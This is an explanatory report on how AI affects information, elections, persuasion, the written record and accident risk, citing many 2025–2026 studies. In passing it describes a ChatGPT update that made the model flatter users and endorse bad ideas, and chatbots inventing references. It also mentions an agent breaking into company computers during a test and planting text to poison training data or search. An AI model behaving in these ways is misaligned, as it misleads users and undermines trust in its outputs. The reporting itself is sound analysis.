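Part of the earlier rise may be a side effect of making chatbots more helpful. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that companies had changed their chatbots to decline fewer questions and to search the web, which made some answers more accurate but introduced falsehoods into others. Similarly, the assistants in the EBU audit refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first test. But NewsGuard's figures come from a changing set of chatbots and news stories, and the January test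 used only ten false claims, so they show a rough trend at best.

By the summer of 2026 the results were better. NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had recently promoted. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some of the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution.

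The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also got mixed results when it asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. The most common weaknesses included out-of-date facts and rules from one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. For example, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini gave the wrong figure for migrants crossing the Channel in the first half of the year because it subtracted July's arrivals from a total that also included 1 August.

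Errors like these, such as naming the wrong prime minister or miscounting a total, are a nuisance, and occasionally a serious one for the person who relies on them. But they are scattered, so they don't push the public in any particular direction.

Unintended errors would distort a collective decision only if many people also depended on chatbots and failed to check what they read. Few people depend on them so far. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of 45 countries and territories found that 10% of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, but only 1% called them their main source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* describes a survey by the media regulator Ofcom, which found that 21% of British adults had used AI for news in the past month and 77% had used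 the BBC.

Only 4% of people in the Reuters Institute survey often or always clicked from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. If chatbots become a main source of news, most readers probably won't check the source and so won't notice the chatbots' errors.

### Voting information in the 2026 midterms

A chatbot's wrong answer about how to vote can do harm even if it doesn't change the voter's opinions. Several groups therefore tested chatbots on voting deadlines and procedures, as well as on candidates, before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

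Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned tests of seven AI products. In October, 13.9% of their answers about voting procedures were out of date or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have made someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for voters in a Michigan district were later than the real ones.

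Anthropic objected that the testers had partly used its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar.

Other groups reported much higher rates. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers. Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found at least one in 32.5% of answers. IFPG's comparable figure for clear factual errors, across all its questions, was 5.1%. The groups asked different questions and had different standards for what counted as an error, so quoting only one of these percentages could make chatbots look either hopeless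 or fairly dependable. In some tests, a long answer counts as a failure if it gets one detail of a candidate's career wrong, though such an error hardly matters to a voter.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look for election information. Suppose that each of them asked one question about how to vote and believed the answer. At IFPG's rate of 5.9%, the share of Americans with misleading information would be:

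0.4 × 0.059 ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4%

The true share was probably below 2.4%, because many people will have asked only about candidates or seen the right date elsewhere. Even so, 2.4% would be a lot of people, which is a good reason to fix the errors. The lost votes would change a result only if the race was close and most of them came from one side. The errors may affect some voters more than others, though. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, found an average gap of 16% between the quality of answers in English and in Spanish on some questions.

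All of these tests measured what chatbots produced, not whether anyone stayed at home or voted differently as a result. The Brennan Center's testers also pressed chatbots to endorse conspiracy theories about elections, but the chatbots kept rejecting them. So a voter who already suspected fraud might have got better information from a chatbot than from friends.

### Can AI propaganda change people's minds?

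To change how people vote or otherwise act, propaganda has to reach them and persuade them, and the effect has to last until they act. The best evidence on persuasion comes from experiments in which people argue about politics with an AI system.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average setup moved people by 9.4 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Among participants the researchers contacted again a month later,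 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

In these experiments, giving the model personal information about each reader added less than half a point to its persuasive effect, although many people fear propaganda tailored to a reader's personality and opinions. The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions, each with a different approach to persuasion. The most effective set told the model to use plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

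Many of the models' claims were wrong. Across all the experiments, checkers rated 81% of them as accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with information, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive setup would move people by 15.9 points and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

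The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of misinformation without anyone deciding to lie.

Hackenburg and his team also had a small, freely available model write a dozen possible replies, and trained a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, where any safeguards that OpenAI or Google build into their own products don't apply.

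In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, in experiments, AI-generated content could be as effective as human writing. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI could be more persuasive than experts. They matched online participants in Britain with either an AI model or a human persuader, without saying which. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

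| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any moment in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap a little. The AI normally wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters.

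The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Participants couldn't tell which claims to believe. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7 pence compared with a neutral chat, and AI raised it by 21 pence. So the effect extended to what people did as well as the opinions they reported, although giving away pennies from a study bonus is easy to agree to.

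Most of the persuasive effect then wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the researchers contacted participants again. AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

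These results support the worry that AI can change a willing reader's opinion in 15 minutes, better than almost any person could by text, and that the reader won't notice which parts were false. But little of the effect of one conversation remains after several months, so a propagandist would need to reach people shortly before a decision or keep talking to them.

### What influence operations have done so far

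One fear is that someone will build a network of AI personas, each with its own name and history, that befriend people online and talk with them for months. Because one program could coordinate thousands of these personas, they could argue for a fringe opinion and also make it look popular.

Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, citing among other sources a case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and a report by Anthropic on misuse of its models. Such work has always been limited by the number of people a campaign could hire, and AI removes much of that limit.

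Most of the documented activity is cruder. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin website has used AI to publish more articles. In late October 2026, a clip circulated in which a supposed former student accused a Senate candidate in Texas of sexual misconduct. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP concluded that the clip was probably altered with AI. The allegation was unfounded and bore the marks of a Russian campaign.

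Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot also repeated the clip's allegation when NewsGuard asked about it, giving it a second route to the public. When AFP repeated the test after the debunking had spread, the tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft explained that little reliable information had been available at the time of the first test. That is true of almost any new lie, and a false story released two days before a vote may influence voters before the tools can correct it.

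It is still a projection from these cases that large numbers of AI personas could persuade the public. An account can hold thousands of conversations only if thousands of people reply, and platforms can make it harder for automated accounts to operate. The effect of repeated conversations with the same persona is also unknown, and Hackenburg and his team list it among the questions for future research. The 1.9 points left by a single conversation would understate the danger if each conversation adds to the last, but might overstate it if people get bored or suspicious.

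### Sheer volume

Machine-written filler can leave people less informed even if they believe none of it, by displacing the reporting they would otherwise have seen or making it much harder to find.

AI writes a growing share of social media posts. But people have limited time to read, and articles that nobody reads have no effect. There is little sign that AI-generated content has displaced established news in Britain. Ofcom estimates that adults there spend 72 minutes a day on news, and three-quarters of them use the BBC.

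Unread articles may still matter if a machine reads them. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about claims that its staff were investigating and recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about pictures from breaking news. One Gemini model wrongly stated that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and offered links to fake news articles as evidence. Almost nobody needs to visit a fake site for its contents to spread this way. (The same material can also end up in the data that companies use to train new models.)

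AI may do more harm by weakening the supply of good information than by adding bad information. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot or a search summary has less reason to visit the newspaper that did the reporting, and newspapers need visitors to earn money. The EBU and BBC report that the *Financial Times* has lost 25% to 30% of its traffic from search. One newspaper's figure doesn't establish a general decline, and a paper with loyal subscribers can survive such a loss better than a local one. But if a region loses its only reporters, correcting chatbots' errors won't supply the facts those reporters would have collected.

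Trust in news has also fallen. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 37% of people trusted most news, the lowest share since 2015. This fall can't be attributed to AI without more evidence, because people have many other reasons to distrust the media. But AI could reduce trust further. In the BBC's research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

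### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is peculiar because it doesn't require anybody to make a fake.

A politician's false claim that a real recording is fake damages public decisions only if three conditions hold. First, the claim must persuade people who would otherwise have held the politician to account, not just supporters who would have forgiven the offence anyway. Second, the recording must be the main evidence, because the claim achieves little if there are witnesses, documents or a second camera. Third, there must be no authority that both sides trust to judge whether the recording is real.

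AI is not yet a good judge of whether images and recordings are genuine. The Brennan Center found that most of the chatbots it tested had only limited success in recognising AI-generated images. In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of the Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II Moon mission. A tool that often accepts fakes also can't do much to help when a liar dismisses a genuine recording as fake, because its approval is weak evidence that the recording is real.

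Better detection would help only with people who trust whoever runs the detector. Long before AI, courts and newspapers dealt with forged letters by asking where a document came from and who had handled it, and they can do the same with recordings. These checks take time, so dismissing a real recording as fake is probably most useful to a politician who has to survive only the next few days.

### The sceptics' case

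Sceptics think that misinformation is limited by how many people want it and whether anyone puts it in front of everyone else, not by the supply of falsehoods. Long before chatbots, anyone who wanted a story about a stolen election or a dangerous vaccine could find more than they had time to read. On this view, AI makes it easier to produce falsehoods, but that was already easy.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge limits to their own findings. They point out that the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness, so reach can matter more. They also note that firm opinions and short attention spans have always made it hard to change many minds for long. Their participants were paid to discuss policy with a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do unpaid. They also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, in which Coppock, Hill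 and Vavreck found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience.

The importance of reach is easy to see in a simple estimate:

average shift across the public ≈ share of people reached × shift in each person reached

If a campaign gets 5% of voters to have one conversation each, and 1.9 points of the effect remain months later, the average shift across all voters is about 0.1 points. If the conversations take place just before the vote, when the effect is still 12.9 points, the average shift is about 0.6 points. These figures measure agreement with a policy, and fewer people will change their vote than change their opinion on one issue. Shifts this small would put only a very close election at risk, and an opposing campaign with the same tools could cancel out part of them.

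Events around the 2026 elections mostly fit the sceptics' view. Ofcom asked 5,550 people in England, Scotland and Wales where they had found information about the May elections, and they mostly cited the parties' own communications and broadcast news. Before the US midterms, researchers found many wrong answers from AI and at least one probable foreign fake, but wrong answers are weak evidence that AI changed election results.

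The persuasion experiments answer two of the objections: that machine-written arguments are no better than what human campaigners already produce, and that people will learn to discount anything a machine writes. In text, the machine-written arguments are clearly better, and researchers haven't so far found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. The objections about reach and attention still stand, and the September follow-up strengthened the one about lasting effects.

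The objection about reach applies less to ordinary chatbots than to propagandists' bots. A covert persona has to find its audience, but hundreds of millions of people already choose to use a chatbot every week, and some of them ask about politics. Companies that run chatbots can decide which positions their models will argue for, and Hackenburg and his team warn that this could give those companies considerable power over public debate, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. A government could try to use this power by pressuring a company. Because a few products answer so many people's questions, the same slant or mistake in one of them would reach millions of users at once.

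## What happens to the written record that people and AI models learn from?

Chatbots can answer questions because companies train AI models on what people have written, including web pages, scientific papers and reference works such as Wikipedia. Many chatbots also search this record before they answer. People now use the same chatbots to add to it.

The written record changes as new text comes in and old text disappears or goes out of date. AI could lower its quality by adding poor text or by giving people less reason to add good text. One bad article makes no difference, but a change in the proportion of good to poor text might. The argument about accumulated damage requires harm that outlasts its cause, and the record is a natural place to look for such harm because text stays around for years.

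### How much of the web is AI-written?

Researchers estimate the share of AI-written text using detectors, programs that look for word choices and sentence patterns typical of AI. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used a detector made by the company Pangram to check the longest paragraph of each newly published page in a sample from the Internet Archive. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a free Pangram detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that scans the web about once a month.

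*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same free detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages from the same archive, and corrected for the detector's mistakes. According to Axios's *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite counted only articles, blog posts and listicles.

| Source | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
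|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New websites, mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New articles, early 2026 | About 50%, counting only those written mainly by AI |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, August 2026 | About 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |

The share of AI-written pages is higher among new pages than across the whole web because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Graphite's figure for new pages has stayed near 50% for more than a year, but even a constant share of new pages raises the overall share as old pages vanish. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

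The two estimates for English-language pages are hard to reconcile. They are a month apart and use the same detector and archive, yet one is three times the other. Part of the reason is that Bestvater and colleagues reported a raw count. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, and the usual correction is:

true share ≈ (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

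According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the essay, the free detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests. The corrected share would then be:

(0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.725 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13, or 13%

That is still far below 32.8%. The choice of pages and settings probably explains more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed many that a detector can't classify. They also seem to have used a less cautious setting, since their detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, though their model corrects for this. Until somebody applies both methods to the same pages, the share for English could be from a tenth to a third.

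Estimates for other languages are less reliable. The free detector caught only 36% of AI-generated text in a multilingual test, and it wrongly flagged 28.5% of older bilingual pages. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector on pages containing English, but they calculated that it did little or no better than chance on web pages. Their main estimate therefore depends mostly on one tool and a large correction. The upward trend is much better supported than the exact percentage, because every team found it.

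AI text is most common on little-visited websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, and on 11.6% of pages from the few hundred best-connected sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The figure for American government and university sites was about 6%. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit by Russell and colleagues of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local papers.

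This reduces the harm to human readers, who mostly visit well-known sites. It protects AI models less, because developers collect text in bulk and the two least-connected groups of sites hold about 70% of the pages.

"AI text" also includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up. None of these figures measures whether the text is wrong. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant tendency for factual errors to increase as AI text became more common, but with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a small effect. They also found that AI pages were much more cheerful than other pages and more similar to one another in meaning, with a similarity score 33% higher. Most of the American adults they surveyed believed that AI was making the web less accurate, but so far there is better evidence that it is making web pages more alike.

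### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers should be among the best-protected parts of the record, since other experts usually check them before a journal publishes them. Their references are easy to check because each cited work either exists or doesn't. Yet chatbots often invent references. In one test of 13 models, cited in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95% across models.

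Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some genuine references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only failures above the rate from before chatbots. By August 2025, this excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of their four collections. It was 1.9% in the fourth, the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a site for unpublished papers in social science and law. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend continued to the end of the year.

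*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study of biomedical papers by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* found invented references in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 (about 0.2%) in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues found much higher numbers. In their study, the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, and even the smallest of these increases is about nine times the 2025 rate for biomedical papers.

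The *Lancet* study counted individual references it identified as fabricated, and may have missed many. A statistical excess could also include references that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons. Both methods show a steep rise, and so do smaller studies. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at one computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Specialists in language AI make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three of the field's main conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent one.

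Moderators and reviewers catch few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% get past the moderators of arXiv, a large site for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. They also traced 2,241 biology papers from a similar site to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

The same data hint that some researchers are mass-producing papers. Researchers who cited invented works had published much less than comparable colleagues before 2023. By 2025 their output relative to those colleagues had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. Some of them may be newcomers whom AI has helped to write up good work. But if the least careful researchers are increasing their output the most, the average quality of the literature will fall even if nobody else changes how they work.

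An invented reference usually does little damage by itself, because anyone who looks for the source will find that it doesn't exist. It matters more as a sign that the authors didn't read what they cited. A chatbot's mistake about what a real study found would be harder to catch, because searching for the title wouldn't reveal it. Most papers with invented references contain only a few, mixed in with real ones, so journals can't solve the problem by rejecting a small number of obviously fake papers.

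### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in AI models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The idea comes from Shumailov and colleagues, whose 2024 paper is the usual starting point for later work, including *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025).

Suppose that one document in 1,000 describes a certain rare disease, and that each new model learns from 1,000 documents. Suppose also that the model is a perfect mimic, which writes about each subject exactly as often as its training documents do. Collapse can still happen, in three steps:

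1. **Sampling error.** The 1,000 documents are a random sample, so they never match the world exactly. They might include two about the disease, or none.
2. **Loss of rare cases.** The chance that the sample contains none is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. A common subject runs almost no such risk.
3. **Compounding.** The next model learns only from what the last one wrote. If the disease has vanished, it can't come back, and if it has survived, it runs the risk again. The chance that it has gone rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

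Real models aren't perfect mimics, so they add errors of their own at every step.

This account assumes that developers discard the old training documents with each new generation of models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can keep the old data and add the new text to it. They worked with linear models, for which the calculation can be done exactly. The simplest case shows why keeping the old data changes the result. Each model estimates an average, such as mean height, and *v* is the expected squared error from one batch of genuine measurements. Each later batch consists of values that the latest model generated.

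If the new batch replaces the old data, each model inherits the last one's error and adds a fresh *v*. After *n* generations:

error = *n* × *v*

If the old data stay, the new batch is only one part in *n* of the total. Its fresh error therefore counts for 1/*n* as much, or 1/*n*² once squared:

error = *v* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10 times its first value if each new batch of data replaces the last, but about 1.55 times if the old data stay. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites a follow-up by Dey and Donoho, whose title describes the π²/6 result as universal.

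The comparison leaves out the accuracy lost by not having new human data. If all ten batches had been genuine measurements, the error would have fallen to a tenth of what it was after the first batch. With nine artificial batches, it is 1.55 times what it was after the first batch, so the artificial data made the estimate worse.

That helps explain why later papers seem to contradict one another. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% artificial data can stop a model from improving. It also concludes that carefully accumulating data can avoid catastrophic results. Both can be true, because a model can stop improving without continually getting worse.

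Researchers widely agree about the worst case, in which models train only on artificial data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in that case, and cites work showing that a high enough proportion of real data keeps models stable. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes a proof that in one idealised setting the damage grows at least with the square of the number of generations, but also argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome. Researchers still disagree about whether keeping old data prevents collapse or only delays it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, models may need fresh human data in every generation to stay reliable in the long run.

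Outside these models, developers can keep the old data. Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008, and its pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text. But an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events. To cover those, developers need recent human writing, which they have to separate from AI text.

The free Pangram detector gives a rough idea of how well they could do it. If 32.8% of English pages contain AI text, and the detector catches 72.5% of those and wrongly removes 4.5% of the others, the AI share of what remains is:

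(0.328 × 0.275) ÷ (0.328 × 0.275 + 0.672 × 0.955) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

So filtering would remove most of the AI text but leave a good deal behind. Better detectors exist, but developers would have to run them on billions of pages. Dolezal and colleagues add that AI text probably won't harm later stages of training, which mostly use data made for the purpose. It is unclear whether the theory applies when many different models write the text, as they do on the web.

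For these reasons, model collapse is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It could make AI progress slower and more expensive, and models would probably get worse first at rare subjects and small languages. But a company whose new model turned out worse than the old one could keep using the old one.

### Planted text

People can also contaminate the record on purpose, by planting text for models to train on or for chatbots to find when they search. Researchers have shown that both can work.

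The clearest practical evidence comes from search, which is how the false stories about King Charles and the Texas Senate candidate reached chatbot users. In the Texas case, fact-checkers' articles were enough to correct the chatbots' answers. Planted text is most likely to work on subjects that nobody else has written about.

Text in a training set is harder to deal with, because deleting the web page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to retrain the model or correct it in some other way. Planted text would do large-scale harm only if it changed how a widely used model behaves on something important and the change got past the developer's tests. Wrong answers about individual news stories are far less serious than such a change.

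### Knowledge collapse

AI might do more damage by leading people to write less in public. Programmers used to post their problems on the website Stack Overflow, where the answers also helped others who later had the same problem. Many now ask a chatbot in private. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in the knowledge that people share on the site. Wikipedia seems to have a similar problem. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reports a finding by Lyu and colleagues that people read and write fewer articles there on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

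Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of where this could lead. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. The model has four main assumptions:

- Knowledge of the particular case is useless without general knowledge.
- When people study their own case, they also add a little to everyone's general knowledge, but they get no personal reward for that part.
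- AI gives advice about the particular case, so people who have it make less effort themselves.
- The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date.

Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge (strictly, how precisely people know the facts they share), *E* what people's efforts add to it in one period, and *d* the speed at which the world changes. Then:

1 ÷ next *X* = 1 ÷ (*X* + *E*) + *d*

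With *d* = 0.1 and *X* = 5, the stock stays at 5 if people add 5 in each period. If AI advice leads them to add only 2.5, it falls to about 4.3 in the next period. It would settle at about 3.9 if they kept adding 2.5, but less general knowledge makes it less rewarding to study one's own case, so people make even less effort and the stock falls further.

Whether the decline stops depends on how much less effort people make when the reward for learning falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, the stock of general knowledge settles at a lower but positive level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, the stock recovers from small losses only while it is above a tipping point, and below that point it dwindles towards nothing. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, the stock dwindles from any starting level, which would leave people with excellent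 advice about their own cases but no general knowledge to help them use it.

Recovery is possible in the model, but demanding. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on this kind of AI until knowledge has recovered past the tipping point, and then permanently limit the AI's accuracy. The equations also imply that the moratorium has to begin before the stock of knowledge falls below a second, lower tipping point, which exists even without AI. Below that point, a moratorium can't bring the knowledge back.

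Better sharing of knowledge between people helps in every version of the model, though with diminishing returns. In a very large community, each tenfold increase in size raises the accuracy society can tolerate by about the same amount. In large communities with a tipping point, the most beneficial accuracy is more than 80% of the level that causes complete collapse, so a regulator would need to measure both precisely.

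The model shows that collapse is possible under these assumptions, but not that it is likely. The critical figure of 4 comes from the equations, and the paper doesn't establish which professions or countries exceed it. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that compulsory training, as in medicine, makes collapse less likely by guaranteeing a minimum of learning.

They also assume at first that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. When they let AI produce some knowledge on its own, the stock of general knowledge falls to a low level instead of zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model belongs to a single generation with the same preferences, so there are no older people with a reason to pass on what they know. This omission is serious because schools, apprenticeships and families exist largely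 to pass on knowledge.

Kallel concludes that catastrophe isn't guaranteed and that the remedy is better ways to collect and check human knowledge. The design of the AI systems could also matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI that gathers people's beliefs and feeds them back to them. In this model, specialised systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improved learning. Replacing them with one global system made people worse informed about at least one thing.

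The fall in activity on Stack Overflow fits the first step of knowledge collapse, in which people share less. It doesn't show that programmers know less, because they may be learning the same things from a chatbot. A better warning sign would be a field in which neither people nor AI can solve a growing number of the kinds of problems that people used to solve.

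## How do accidents with present AI systems spread?

Knowledge collapse would take years, and it could happen even if every AI system worked as its makers intended. Accidents happen faster and are easier to see. Examples include a chatbot giving bad advice to a suicidal person and an agent breaking into a company's computers during a test.

Most software faults stay small. A fault can grow large if huge numbers of people use the faulty system, if systems that should back each other up share a weakness, or if each failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

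### Scale of use

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another estimate was that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning suicide. OpenAI described such conversations as extremely rare. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025):

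800 million × 0.0007 ≈ 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning

These counts don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some of the people counted aren't ill, because OpenAI's detection system raises false alarms. When a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the count. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 people a week, most of the 560,000.

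Many of the others were probably ill before they used ChatGPT. In national surveys, about one American adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some of those people use ChatGPT. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are in distress and nobody else is awake. OpenAI's estimates can't show that ChatGPT made people ill, because they don't compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or follow the same people over time.

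The chatbot's replies are easier to judge. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems. The older version followed the company's guidelines in 27% of them and the updated version in 92%. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose conversations that models tend to get wrong, so the failure rate in ordinary use was surely much lower. It also wrote the guidelines and ran the grading. The clinicians it recruited to judge replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

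If even 1% of the 1.2 million received a reply that made them more likely to attempt suicide, that would be 12,000 people in one week, whereas a doctor who failed 1% of suicidal patients might harm a handful in a career. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Transcripts in such cases can show what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it.

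A change to the model also reaches everyone at about the same time, faster than any health service could retrain all its staff. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. But OpenAI estimates that the later GPT-5 update reduced the share of replies that broke the guidelines by about 65%, both in real conversations about suicide and in those about psychosis and similar conditions.

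Harm of this kind can affect many people without spreading from one to another. If a thousand people each get bad advice, each is harmed separately, and hospitals, banks and power stations keep running. A fault can bring those down only if it gets into the systems that run them.

### Shared weaknesses

Engineers often guard against failure by installing a spare. If two systems each fail independently on one day in 100, both will fail together on only one day in 10,000. But if both fail because they depend on the same faulty part, which engineers call a common-mode failure, they fail together on one day in 100 and the spare adds no protection.

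The best recent example of how such accidents could spread is a software failure unrelated to AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed the Windows computers that received it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Recovery took days because staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Parametrix, an insurance analyst, estimated the direct losses of America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

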